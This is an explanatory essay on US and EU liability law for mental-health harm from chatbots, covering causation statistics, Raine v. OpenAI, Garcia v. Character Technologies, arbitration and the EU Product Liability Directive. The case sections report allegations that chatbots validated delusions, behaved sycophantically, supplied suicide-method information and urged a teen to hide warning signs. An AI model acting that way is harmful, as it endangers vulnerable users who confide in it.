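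Some compensation schemes use probability to judge whether work caused a cancer. *Methods to recognize work-related cancer in workplaces* describes national insurance schemes that accept a cancer as work-related if the exposure doubled the risk. South Korean compensation cases have relied on calculated probabilities of causation since 2005, according to *Probability of causation for occupational cancer after exposure to ionizing radiation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2018).

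The formula gives only a lower bound, even when the study behind it is sound. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) explains that epidemiological evidence can at best give a range, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the exposure. Some users say a chatbot helped them avoid a crisis. Suppose ten people would have become manic without the chatbot, and it prevents four of those cases but makes nine other people manic. There are now 15 cases instead of ten, so the relative risk is 1.5 and the formula gives 33%. Yet the chatbot caused nine of the 15 cases, or 60%. A relative risk below 2 therefore does not prove that causation is unlikely, as *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) points out.

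The formula can also understate causation when an exposure brings an illness forward. A court counts an exposure as a cause if the illness would otherwise have come later, according to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*. But a study that counts cases over a fixed period may miss this change in timing. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an example with two pairs of twins, in which one twin from each pair is exposed. In one pair, both twins die before the study ends, the exposed twin first. In the other pair, neither dies. The exposed and unexposed groups each have one death, so the relative risk is 1 and the formula gives zero, although the exposure hastened the only death in the exposed group.

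Bipolar episodes recur, so a chatbot might bring on in March an episode that would otherwise have come in September. A study that counted patients with an episode that year would show no difference. Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015), a post on a defence lawyer's blog, argues that researchers can calculate relative risk within specific time windows, which would catch some of these cases. But shorter windows contain fewer cases, a serious problem when an adequate chatbot study already needs tens of thousands of people. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* also shows that even rates that account for timing can miss part of the effect.

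Defendants can object that the observed relative risk may be too high because distressed people seek out chatbots. It is also an estimate with a margin of error, and *Causality and Association* (2007) reports an argument that courts should require the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to exceed 2. In a study with few cases, meeting that requirement might take an observed relative risk of 3 or 4.

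A group average can also hide large differences between people. Green and colleagues quote an example in which a relative risk of 1.5 is the average of a fivefold risk for 10% of people and a 1.1-fold risk for everyone else. The probability of causation is 80% for someone in the small group and 9% for someone in the large one. If chatbots are dangerous mainly to people prone to psychosis, an average across all users would be misleading for nearly everyone.

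### Evidence about the individual

Judges disagree about whether a relative risk of 2 is a requirement or a useful reference point. Green and colleagues cite a federal judge who treated it as evidence to weigh with the rest, not as a "password" that settles the matter. Most courts do not require claimants to produce epidemiological evidence. The Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (2025) has replaced Green and colleagues' 2011 chapter, but Tortini's *The 4th Reference Manual’s Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease* (2026) reports that the new epidemiology chapter keeps much of it.

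A claimant can improve on the group figure by ruling out other causes. Green and colleagues suppose that genes account for half of the background cases of a disease. If 10 in 10,000 people normally fall ill, and 15 do after an exposure, then ruling out the genetic cause for one patient leaves five background cases and five extra ones. The probability that the exposure caused her illness rises from 33% to 50%, so any relative risk above 1.5 would make it more likely than not. Dana's probability may instead fall, because she has the main known risk factor for mania.

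Ruling out other causes doesn't help unless the expert can also show that the suspected cause is capable of producing the illness. One way to show this without a large study is to check whether symptoms stop when the exposure stops and return when it resumes. In 1999 a federal appeals court let an expert rely partly on this pattern in a worker's claim that talc caused his sinus disease. Chatbot cases rarely allow such a clear comparison. Dana lost her phone when she entered hospital, but she also received medication and slept regularly there.

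Unlike most people injured by chemicals, she has a record of her exposure. Chat logs can show how long she talked each night, when her first strange belief appeared and who raised it. They can also show whether the chatbot questioned the belief or built on it, and whether it suggested a doctor. A psychiatrist can compare these dates with her prescriptions, her work attendance and what her family noticed. If the first sign of mania came before the first long night of conversation, her claim is much weaker.

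Word counts from chat logs are limited evidence that a chatbot caused harm. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* describes Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who wrote about a suffering "flourishing mind" on the back of a painting before he died. His father told KQED that "eudaimonia" (the Greek idea of living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. The match suggests that ideas from the chats had become important to Mathias, but it doesn't show whether he or ChatGPT raised them first, or whether they contributed to his death.

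Logs also leave out most of a person's life, such as arguments at home, drug use, sleep, and conversations with other people or other chatbots. Users sometimes lie to a chatbot or write fiction with it. A log also can't show what would have happened if the chatbot had replied differently. An expert could feed Dana's messages to a safer model, and better replies would be good evidence that a better design was possible. But after the first different reply, the real Dana would probably have written something else, so the rest of the log can't be used to work out how the conversation would have gone.

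### The dispute in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents describe a gradual change in how he used ChatGPT in their complaint, *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), filed that August. He started using it for homework in September 2024. Late that autumn he told it he felt no happiness, and it discussed emotional numbness without suggesting professional help. In December he wrote that he found the possibility of suicide calming, and it answered that many anxious people take comfort in imagining an escape.

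His parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods from January, kept talking to him after he showed it evidence of attempts in March, and urged him to hide a warning sign that he wanted his family to find. They blame design choices in GPT-4o, including its memory for personal details, human-like manner, sycophancy and tendency to prolong conversations.

OpenAI replied in November 2025 that the death was "not caused by ChatGPT". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company relied on Adam's own statements that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used the chatbot, and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), the company also said he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly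 reached out to people he trusted. IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine* reports that the company also blamed his misuse of the product.

His earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to the but-for test because they make it more likely that he would have died without ChatGPT. But he had lived with them for years, and most teenagers who have such thoughts do not die by suicide. His parents can argue that ChatGPT was the new factor in his last months. OpenAI can point to other changes, including the recent deaths of his grandmother and his dog, which his parents mention in their own complaint. If the jury finds that ChatGPT did make the difference, his vulnerability is no defence, because defendants must take their victims as they find them.

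The referrals support both sides. They are evidence that ChatGPT directed him towards help, and perhaps that nothing it wrote would have saved him. But they also indicate that the software detected the danger more than 100 times and kept the conversation going, which makes it hard to call the death unforeseeable. The misuse argument looks weaker where the alleged misuse was a distressed teenager talking about his distress, since OpenAI knew that many users did this.

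Both sides quote numbers from the same logs. Fortune (2025) reports that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. The six-to-one ratio is less damning than it sounds, because the 1,275 could include replies that recommended a suicide prevention line. The flags are stronger evidence, because they suggest that the company had a working detector and could have connected it to a more forceful intervention.

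OpenAI objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted "selective portions" of the chats, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. By December the Raines had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed. Selective quotation matters because a few dreadful messages can show that a product was defective, but a jury needs the rest of the conversation to judge how those messages affected Adam Raine.

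### Sharing fault with the user

A jury that finds against the company may still assign part of the fault to the injured person. In California and some other states, the court reduces the award by that share. If Dana were 20% at fault for ignoring advice to sleep and see her doctor, she would receive $120,000 of her $150,000. In many other states, a claimant who is at least 50% or 51% at fault receives nothing, and in a few, a claimant with any fault receives nothing. Courts also differ on whether to hold a mentally ill person to the standard of care expected of a healthy one.

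People may blame the chatbot itself, which complicates these claims because software cannot be a defendant. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, an experiment published in November 2026, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each judged two of four fictional cases, which involved a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. They divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that supplied the AI and the AI system. Of the 190 who passed an attention check in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the blame at least once.

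The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked participants to divide the blame again. In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73%), participants moved blame to the victim, the user or both, although the company could have taken all of the AI's share. Some of these changes only rescaled the remaining shares. One participant first gave the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%, then changed the first three to 12%, 47% and 41%, keeping their proportions about the same. After allowing for rescaling, the researchers still found that blame shifted to victims or users in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%).

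In those cases the victim and the user were different people, but Dana is both. If that participant's percentages applied to her and the company took on the AI's share, she would bear 45% of the fault and could recover in a state with a 50% threshold. If the shares were rescaled instead, she would bear 53% and recover nothing. Nguyen and colleagues suggest making negligent companies and users each liable for the victim's whole award, minus the victim's own share of fault, so that the victim can collect from whichever has money. That would not help Dana, since there is no separate user to collect from.

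None of the cases involved mental illness. Jurors might be gentler with someone who was delusional at the time, or harsher if they think a sensible person would have closed the app. The nearest parallel is the weight-loss case, in which the victim had kidney problems and, in one participant's account, ignored the AI's advice to see a doctor. Participants assigned that victim an average of 64% of the fault, though the researchers had intended about 50%. Families whose relatives were repeatedly referred to help could face a similar judgment.

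### Dana's claim

Suppose a future study finds that heavy chatbot use doubles the risk of mania in the general population, from 10 to 20 cases per 10,000 people over ten weeks. Dana has bipolar disorder, so her risk without a chatbot might be 1,000 per 10,000. If heavy use adds the same ten cases per 10,000 people like her, the total is 1,010 and the probability that the chatbot caused her episode is about 1%. If it instead doubles their risk, the total is 2,000 and the probability is 50%.

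It could be higher still if the chatbot and the illness reinforce each other. Green and colleagues give a relative risk of lung cancer of about 10 for smoking and 5 for asbestos, but 50 to 60 for both together. Nobody yet knows which pattern fits chatbots and bipolar disorder, so even a good study of ordinary users would not settle Dana's case.

Dana's best evidence would be a log showing that the chatbot introduced or elaborated her delusions while she was still sleeping, working and taking her medication, and then discouraged her from calling her doctor. Her psychiatrist would also have to explain why this episode differed from her earlier ones. If the log instead begins with Dana already awake at four in the morning, telling the chatbot about her mission, the company will argue that she already had symptoms and that the chatbot did not cause them. On current medical evidence, she would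 probably lose that argument.

Even with the better log, she might not recover the full $150,000. The jury could decide that she would have needed a short hospital stay anyway and that the chatbot caused $90,000 of her losses. If it put 20% of the fault on her, she would receive $72,000 in California and nothing in a state that bars any claimant who is partly to blame. If it found a 45% chance that the chatbot caused any of her losses, she would receive nothing in either state.

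## Suing the company in American courts

If Dana sued, her lawyers would argue about what caused her illness mostly near the end of the case. First, a judge would decide whether the law allows her claim, and both sides would have to hand over evidence. Most American civil suits end before trial, and no suit over psychological harm from a chatbot appears to have reached a verdict by early December 2026. So far there are only complaints, a few early rulings and one group of secret settlements.

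### The complaint

Complaints against chatbot companies look much alike. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* (2026), the claims in *Lyons v. OpenAI* are strict liability and negligence, each for both defective design and failure to warn, plus wrongful death, a survival action and violation of California's Unfair Competition Law. Wrongful death compensates relatives for their own losses. A survival action lets the dead person's estate sue for what that person could have sued for. Under the Unfair Competition Law, private claimants can get refunds and court orders but not damages for injury.

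The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises eight of the suits against OpenAI. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and the other three concern people who are still alive. Four of the eight rely partly on negligence per se, the rule that breaking a safety law can count as carelessness. The lawyers' motion cites California's criminal laws on manslaughter and aiding a suicide. If a court accepted this theory, the jury would presume that OpenAI was careless unless it could justify its conduct.

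California normally gives an injured person two years to sue. That period can pause if the injury left the person unable to make decisions, which would help someone who spent part of that time in a psychiatric hospital.

### The motion to dismiss in *Garcia*

Companies usually reply with a motion to dismiss, in which they argue that the claimant would have no case even if every allegation were true. The best-known ruling on such a motion by a chatbot company came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google that October.

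The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) took Garcia's allegations as true, as courts must at this stage. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed in May 2025, including wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. Google also stayed in the case. Garcia had alleged that it supplied technology and infrastructure essential to the app, and *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?*, by the law firm Winston & Strawn, explains that this could make it liable as a component maker. Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, finding that Garcia had not properly alleged outrageous conduct, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

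The ruling allowed Garcia to start gathering evidence but did not decide whether her allegations were true. FIRE, a free-speech group that disagrees with the ruling, points out in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that a company has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a federal judge refuses to dismiss a case. Higher courts therefore seldom review such decisions before trial, and most cases settle by then.

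### Product, design and warnings

Strict liability applies to products, while someone who provides a service, such as a hairdresser or an accountant, is liable only for carelessness. OpenAI argues in its court filings that ChatGPT is a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

Character.AI made a similar argument in *Garcia*, and Conway rejected it. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes her reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects" in the app. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it.

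Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, presents *Garcia* as an extension of the approach courts had taken to social media. But the social media rulings differ. In the Californian state cases, the judge threw out the product liability claims in 2023 and kept the negligence claim. The federal judge in charge of similar cases asked, feature by feature, whether the alleged defect resembled a defect in an ordinary product. Neither ruling binds the San Francisco judge handling the cases against OpenAI.

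If that judge decided that ChatGPT is a service, the families could still sue for negligence, but they would lose two advantages of strict liability. In a strict liability claim in California, a claimant who shows that the design caused her injury can require the maker to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. She can also tell the jury about safety improvements that the company made later. In a negligence claim, California's rules of evidence generally keep such improvements from the jury to avoid discouraging companies from making them, unless the company disputes that they were feasible. OpenAI's improved score on its own mental health test is this kind of evidence, so whether a jury hears about it could depend on whether the judge considers ChatGPT a product.

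California has two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The complaint in *Lyons* uses this test's language, arguing that no reasonable consumer would expect a chatbot to "validate a user's paranoid delusions", according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). OpenAI could answer that consumers have no settled expectations about such a new and complicated product, and Californian courts do reserve this test for matters of everyday experience. The second test compares the design's risks with its benefits. To meet it, the families would want an expert to show that a more sceptical chatbot was feasible when their relative used it. Peart and colleagues' finding of a wide gap between rival chatbots would help.

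A failure-to-warn claim depends on what the company knew or should have known about the risk, and on whether a warning would have changed anything. Mathias Habib's father told the Focal that his son would not have touched ChatGPT if he had known there was a risk, which is the testimony such a claim needs. The argument is harder for Dana. A warning on the first evening might have put her off, but by the eighth week she might have taken it as part of the conspiracy.

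### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. If a user defames someone on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but not Facebook. A chatbot company can argue that its model's words come from material other people wrote and from the user's own prompts. This argument seems weak, because a model that composes a new reply is not passing on someone else's post. Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss in *Garcia*, but OpenAI raised it as a defence in *Raine*.

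Social media companies had a stronger Section 230 defence than AI companies do, since users wrote the posts, but it did not stop the Californian cases. The judge explained in *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024) that she let the negligence claim continue because several of its theories did not depend on content published by other people. She rejected the defence again before the first trials, according to *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025).

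The First Amendment, which protects free speech, is a more serious obstacle. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court rejected a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who had died by suicide after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the publisher of a mushroom guide was not liable to readers who were poisoned because of its mistakes. FIRE argues that *Garcia* should have ended the same way.

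Conway let Character.AI invoke its users' right to receive speech, but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output is speech. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represented Garcia, overstated the ruling by summarising it as a finding that the outputs are not protected because no human intended them. Conway's heading includes the words "at this stage", which commentary on Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), reads as an invitation to the defence to try again once the evidence is in. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the conservative think tank AEI, argues that she was wrong to doubt that chatbot replies are speech.

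A chatbot's replies may not qualify for free speech protection if that protection exists only for speakers, because nobody chose the words. But it may also exist for listeners, and a reply can matter as much to its reader as an anonymous pamphlet. The listener's argument seems stronger, and an appeals court could well accept it.

Even so, the families might win. Osbourne sang the same words to everyone, but a chatbot answers one person and may have weeks of evidence about his state of mind. The law also treats some harmful speech as conduct. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), Minnesota's Supreme Court held that the state could not punish a man for encouraging suicide online but could punish assistance, including assistance given in words. By that reasoning, a company would be safer if its chatbot sympathised with a suicidal user than if it gave him practical help with suicide.

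Lawyers for the families try to avoid the problem by suing over design choices, such as memory, long sessions and the lack of any handover to a human. This works well when a missing safeguard would have ended the conversation, but less well for sycophancy, a design choice that affects users only through what the chatbot says.

OpenAI faces the same dispute in a federal suit over a shooting at Florida State University. It asked the court to dismiss the case, saying it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October 2026 the widow of a man who died there argued that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A ruling would concern violence against others, but judges in the suicide cases would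 probably read it closely.

### Terms of use

American users of ChatGPT accept terms that send most disputes to arbitration, a private hearing before a paid arbitrator, unless they opt out within 30 days of opening an account. Arbitrators don't set precedents, and courts rarely overturn their decisions. The terms also cap OpenAI's liability at $100 or a year's fees, whichever is greater. Courts are reluctant to enforce such a cap against someone with a personal injury, but federal law requires them to enforce most arbitration clauses.

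Several of the families have grounds to avoid arbitration. Minors can usually cancel contracts they have signed. In California, an arbitration clause that a person accepted before dying does not generally bind relatives who sue for their own loss, although it can bind the estate. The rule differs elsewhere, and companies do try to enforce these clauses. A Texas mother told the Senate in September 2025 that Character.AI had forced her into arbitration because her son had accepted its terms at 15.

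The arbitration clause is the greatest threat to claims by living adults. To avoid it, they would have to show that it is grossly unfair or that they were too ill to agree to it when they signed up. Still, a company facing many claimants may not want to use the clause because of the fees. In 2020 a federal judge ordered DoorDash, a delivery company, to arbitrate with about 5,000 of its couriers, at a cost of roughly $9.5 million in fees before any hearing began.

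### Purely emotional harm

American courts readily compensate distress that comes with a physical injury. They have traditionally denied compensation when distress is the only injury and the defendant was careless but not malicious, with exceptions that vary by state. Judges have worried that distress is common, easy to exaggerate and hard to verify, and that one careless act can upset an unlimited number of people.

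OpenAI's late 2025 estimate implied that about 1.2 million users a week showed heightened emotional attachment to its chatbot. If each of them could collect $10,000, the company would owe $12 billion, much of it to people who are not unwell.

The first exceptions covered people whom the careless act had touched or nearly touched, such as a pedestrian whom a car just missed. Some states, including Florida, still require a physical impact or physical symptoms in many cases. California and other states also let close relatives recover if they were present when the injury happened and understood it was happening. That rarely helps the parents in these cases, who typically learned of the conversations afterwards. They must rely on wrongful death claims, which in California pay for lost love, company and financial support but not for grief.

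California has another exception that may suit chatbots. In *Potter v. Firestone Tire & Rubber Co.* (1993), its Supreme Court said that a claimant can recover for distress alone if the defendant had taken on a duty to care for her emotional condition, as a therapist does. A company that advertises a companion as a source of comfort might have such a duty, while a company that sells a general assistant could more easily deny having one. But most people who turn to AI for emotional support use general assistants, so the exception may apply mainly to products that injure fewer people.

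| Alleged injury | Likely effect of the rule |
|---|---|
| Death by suicide | None on a wrongful death claim, since death is a bodily injury |
| Self-harm | Little, since the distress comes with a physical injury |
| Psychosis or mania treated in hospital | Uncertain, and worst in states that require an impact or physical symptoms |
| Delusions that cost someone a job or a marriage, without treatment | Serious, because there is no diagnosis to prove the harm |
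| Dependence, or grief over a lost companion | Almost always fatal to the claim |

The rule therefore hurts living plaintiffs most, especially those who recovered without seeing a doctor. More of them may soon be in court. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits against OpenAI that October, one over a death and two over mental health harm.

### Discovery

If the case survives, each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. The families need discovery because the company holds most of the evidence, including the full chat logs and records of its safety tests. The plaintiffs in *Lyons*, for example, allege that OpenAI rushed or ignored its safety procedures before launching GPT-4o, a claim that only internal documents could prove.

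Even a parent may have trouble getting a child's conversations. In her Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) objected to being told that her son's last thoughts and words "belong to a corporation". But judges can move quickly when they see an emergency. In April 2026, a San Francisco judge gave OpenAI a few days to hand over a user's chat logs to lawyers for a woman who accused the user of stalking her, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

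Anyone who sues over a mental illness also puts their psychiatric history in dispute, and the company can ask for therapy notes, old prescriptions and messages to friends. In *Raine*, OpenAI's lawyers reportedly asked for a list of people who attended Adam Raine's memorial. Someone ashamed of what they came to believe may well drop the claim at this point.

After discovery, the company can ask for summary judgment, which ends the case if no reasonable jury could find for the claimant. This is when weak medical evidence would undermine most chatbot claims.

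### Settlements and pending cases

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google settled *Garcia* and four other families' cases, from New York, Colorado and Texas. The families avoided years of litigation, but the terms are secret, so the next family can't find out what a claim like Garcia's is worth. No judge or jury will now decide in those cases whether Character.AI was defective or whether it caused Sewell Setzer's death, and no appeal court will review Conway's ruling, which other judges can follow or ignore.

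The largest group of open cases is the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, which California's courts list as JCCP 5431. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (3 February 2026) coordinated 12 cases from four counties and paused them until a judge took over the group. Coordination puts similar cases before one judge for the stages before trial, but each plaintiff keeps a separate claim.

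The Raines and the bank representing Suzanne Adams's estate opposed the coordination, and OpenAI supported it. Delay is one likely reason for the opposition, since the Raines had sued months before most of the others and now had to wait with them. But coordination also helps claimants, because the same company documents and many of the same experts can be used in every case.

The group had about two dozen cases by a hearing in July, when the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift (2026) in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. The Focal counted 33 on 1 December, all before Judge Ethan Schulman. He does not appear to have set a trial date yet, or to have ruled on whether ChatGPT is a product, on Section 230 or on free speech. Judges overseeing such groups often choose a few cases for bellwether trials, whose results help both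 sides estimate what the rest are worth.

Newer cases may also be harder to coordinate. The group began with cases about GPT-4o, according to Tech Justice Law's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*. Mathias Habib's disputed conversations took place in the spring of 2026 and probably involved a later model, so documents about GPT-4o would help his family less.

*Lyons v. OpenAI* is proceeding separately in federal court. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. His estate brought *Lyons*, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced his belief that people close to him were spying on him and trying to kill him. Adams's estate is suing over her death in the Californian group, and OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause *Lyons* because the two cases overlapped.

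In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg allowed the federal case over Soelberg's suicide to proceed separately from the case over Adams's death. He reasoned that a finding about whether ChatGPT led to Adams's death would not settle whether it led to Soelberg's suicide, and that OpenAI might have known of one risk and not the other. He did not rule on the product or speech questions. Two courts may therefore reach different conclusions about the same chat logs, and a win in the federal case would benefit the estate of Soelberg, who killed Adams.

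Google also faces a suit over its own chatbot. The father of Jonathan Gavalas, who died by suicide at 36, alleges that Gemini drew his son into delusions and sent him to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's airport (O'Brien, 2026). Google replied that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. OpenAI gave a similar answer in *Raine*, and the referrals could likewise count against Google.

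### Suits by state governments

State attorneys general have also sued OpenAI. Florida filed in June 2026. On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own cases, which Bernard and Hendrix (2026) examine in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The eight states' main charge is that OpenAI had no good grounds for telling people, especially parents, that its products were safe. Their examples include encouraging delusions and failing to discourage suicide, and they also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. California followed in November, calling OpenAI a "public nuisance" (KSBY, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026).

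A state that sues a company for misleading consumers has to prove the deception, but usually not that the product made any particular person ill, which makes these suits easier to win in that respect. For the same reason, little of the money would go to people who became ill.

Civil penalties go to the government. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, for instance, a court can order up to $2,500 for each violation, and when the attorney general brings the case, the state and the county where the court sits share the money. Restitution goes to consumers, but it normally returns only what they paid. If Dana had subscribed to ChatGPT Plus at $20 a month, she might get back $60, but if she had used the free version, she would get nothing.

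A nuisance claim can be more useful, because a court can make the defendant pay to reduce the harm. In the opioid litigation, such money has paid for addiction treatment. Such a fund might improve mental health services in Dana's county but would not repay her hospital bill. The states can also negotiate safety changes, which may matter more than the money to people who have not yet been hurt.

### Dana's lawsuit

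Dana would first need a lawyer who will work for a share of the award, usually a third or more. Suppose a lawyer thinks Dana has a 20% chance of winning $120,000, her loss after a 20% reduction for her own fault. A 40% fee would be worth $9,600 on average. A psychiatrist and a software expert would cost several times that, so few lawyers would take her case on its own.

Coordinated cases can split the cost of the work common to all of them. If that work costs $5 million, each case's share is about $150,000 with 33 cases and $10,000 with 500. A modest claim like Dana's probably becomes worth filing only when lawyers expect hundreds of others, or a group settlement that does not examine each claim closely. A family whose child has died will find a lawyer much sooner.

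If she sued, OpenAI could try to move her case to arbitration, since she is a living adult who accepted the terms while she was well. Her hospital stay would help her meet the emotional-harm rule, particularly in California, and her ten weeks of lost sleep might count as a physical symptom in other states. She would also have to give the company her whole psychiatric history, including every earlier episode, and answer questions about it under oath.

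Dana would also have to wait. *Garcia* took about 15 months from complaint to settlement. *Raine* was filed 15 months ago and has not reached trial. If she joined the Californian group in 2027, she might not be paid until 2029 or later, long after her hospital bill fell due.

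## Laws that change what a claimant must prove

In an American court, Dana would have to persuade a judge that a chatbot is a product, then prove that it was defective and caused the harm, using evidence that is mostly in the company's hands. Legislators can settle some of these questions before anyone sues. The European Union has done so for nearly all commercial software, while California and a few other American states have created narrower rights to sue over chatbots.

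### The European directive

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. Each EU member state has to write a directive into its own law. This one covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected that date, which was a day later in the original text.

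Under the directive, software is a product whether people install it or use it over the internet, and an AI company is its manufacturer. The company's liability is strict. People who use a free version can claim too, because the directive covers any product a business supplies in the course of its trade.

Chatbot companies could still argue that the directive does not cover their replies because the replies are just information. The directive does not count information as a product, and gives the content of e-books and media files as examples. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong advice in a newspaper column did not make the newspaper a defective product. The column had advised leaving grated horseradish on aching joints for hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a bad skin reaction.

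That argument looks weak. A newspaper prints words that a person wrote, whereas a chatbot's replies come from running the software. The directive's preamble describes software as able to cause damage "through its execution". It also holds a manufacturer liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. No court has ruled on the point yet.

A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts look at what the public is entitled to expect, so Dana could not rely on her personal expectations. But they also consider the needs of the group the product is meant for, and foreseeable misuse by groups such as children. A company that markets an AI companion to lonely people should therefore expect a stricter standard than one that sells a coding assistant, and neither can make an unsafe product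 safe through warnings alone.

A better product does not prove that an older one was defective. OpenAI's improved score on its own mental health test could help to show what was possible, but it would not establish that the earlier GPT-5 was defective.

### Disclosure and presumptions

Courts in many European countries have limited powers to make a company hand over documents. Under the directive, a claimant who offers enough evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. Dana might ask for her full chat logs, the safety tests for the version she used and any internal reports of similar cases. The court can require the company to compile evidence that does not yet exist in a usable form and to present it so that a layperson can follow it.

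The court must keep disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. A company can also demand evidence from the claimant. Dana would probably have to produce her psychiatric records in Europe, as she would in America.

The claimant still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link, but the directive lists situations in which the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both.

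| Situation | Court presumes | Possible chatbot example |
|---|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | It withholds its safety tests |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this damage | Defect | It exploits a user's mental disability, which the EU's AI Act bans if it causes significant harm |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage | Defect | It starts abusing a distressed user without any prompting |
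| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation | Earlier users of an equally sycophantic version became delusional |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever is likely | Nobody can explain why the model kept agreeing |

The presumption for typical damage would help chatbot users most, but it depends on an established set of similar cases, and so far there are only scattered medical reports and untested lawsuits. If a few early claimants won without it, later claimants could cite their cases.

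The presumption for excessive difficulty is more useful in the meantime. The law's preamble mentions machine learning and the link between a medicine and the onset of an illness, which closely resembles the link Dana has to prove. She would not have to explain how the model works to show that proving her case is excessively difficult.

How much the presumption of causation helps depends on the country. A German judge normally has to be convinced that a fact is true, which is a much higher standard than "more likely than not". If a good study found that a defective design tripled the risk of mania, that would imply a 67% probability that the defect caused a typical user's illness. The study alone would probably not convince a German judge, but it ought to make causation "likely", and the company would then have to prove that the defect was not the cause. Irish courts already decide civil cases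 on the balance of probabilities, so a claimant with the same study might win there without the presumption. If "likely" means more than 50%, the presumption adds little in Ireland.

The directive does not define "likely". Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the European Commission to explain how courts should apply the presumptions.

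### Limits of the directive

The directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised. Under its preamble, a doctor must certify the damage, which must affect the person's general health and be serious enough that it could require treatment. The preamble refers courts to the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, among other things. That classification includes psychosis, mania, depression, and gambling and gaming disorders, but has no category for dependence on a chatbot, so a claimant would need a doctor willing to use a general category for addictive behaviour. Its diagnosis of prolonged grief disorder requires the death of a person, so it would exclude users who lost a chatbot companion to a software update.

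A person with a recognised illness can claim all the financial losses that follow from it. Each country decides whether people can claim for suffering, and how much, and whether relatives can claim for their own losses from the injury.

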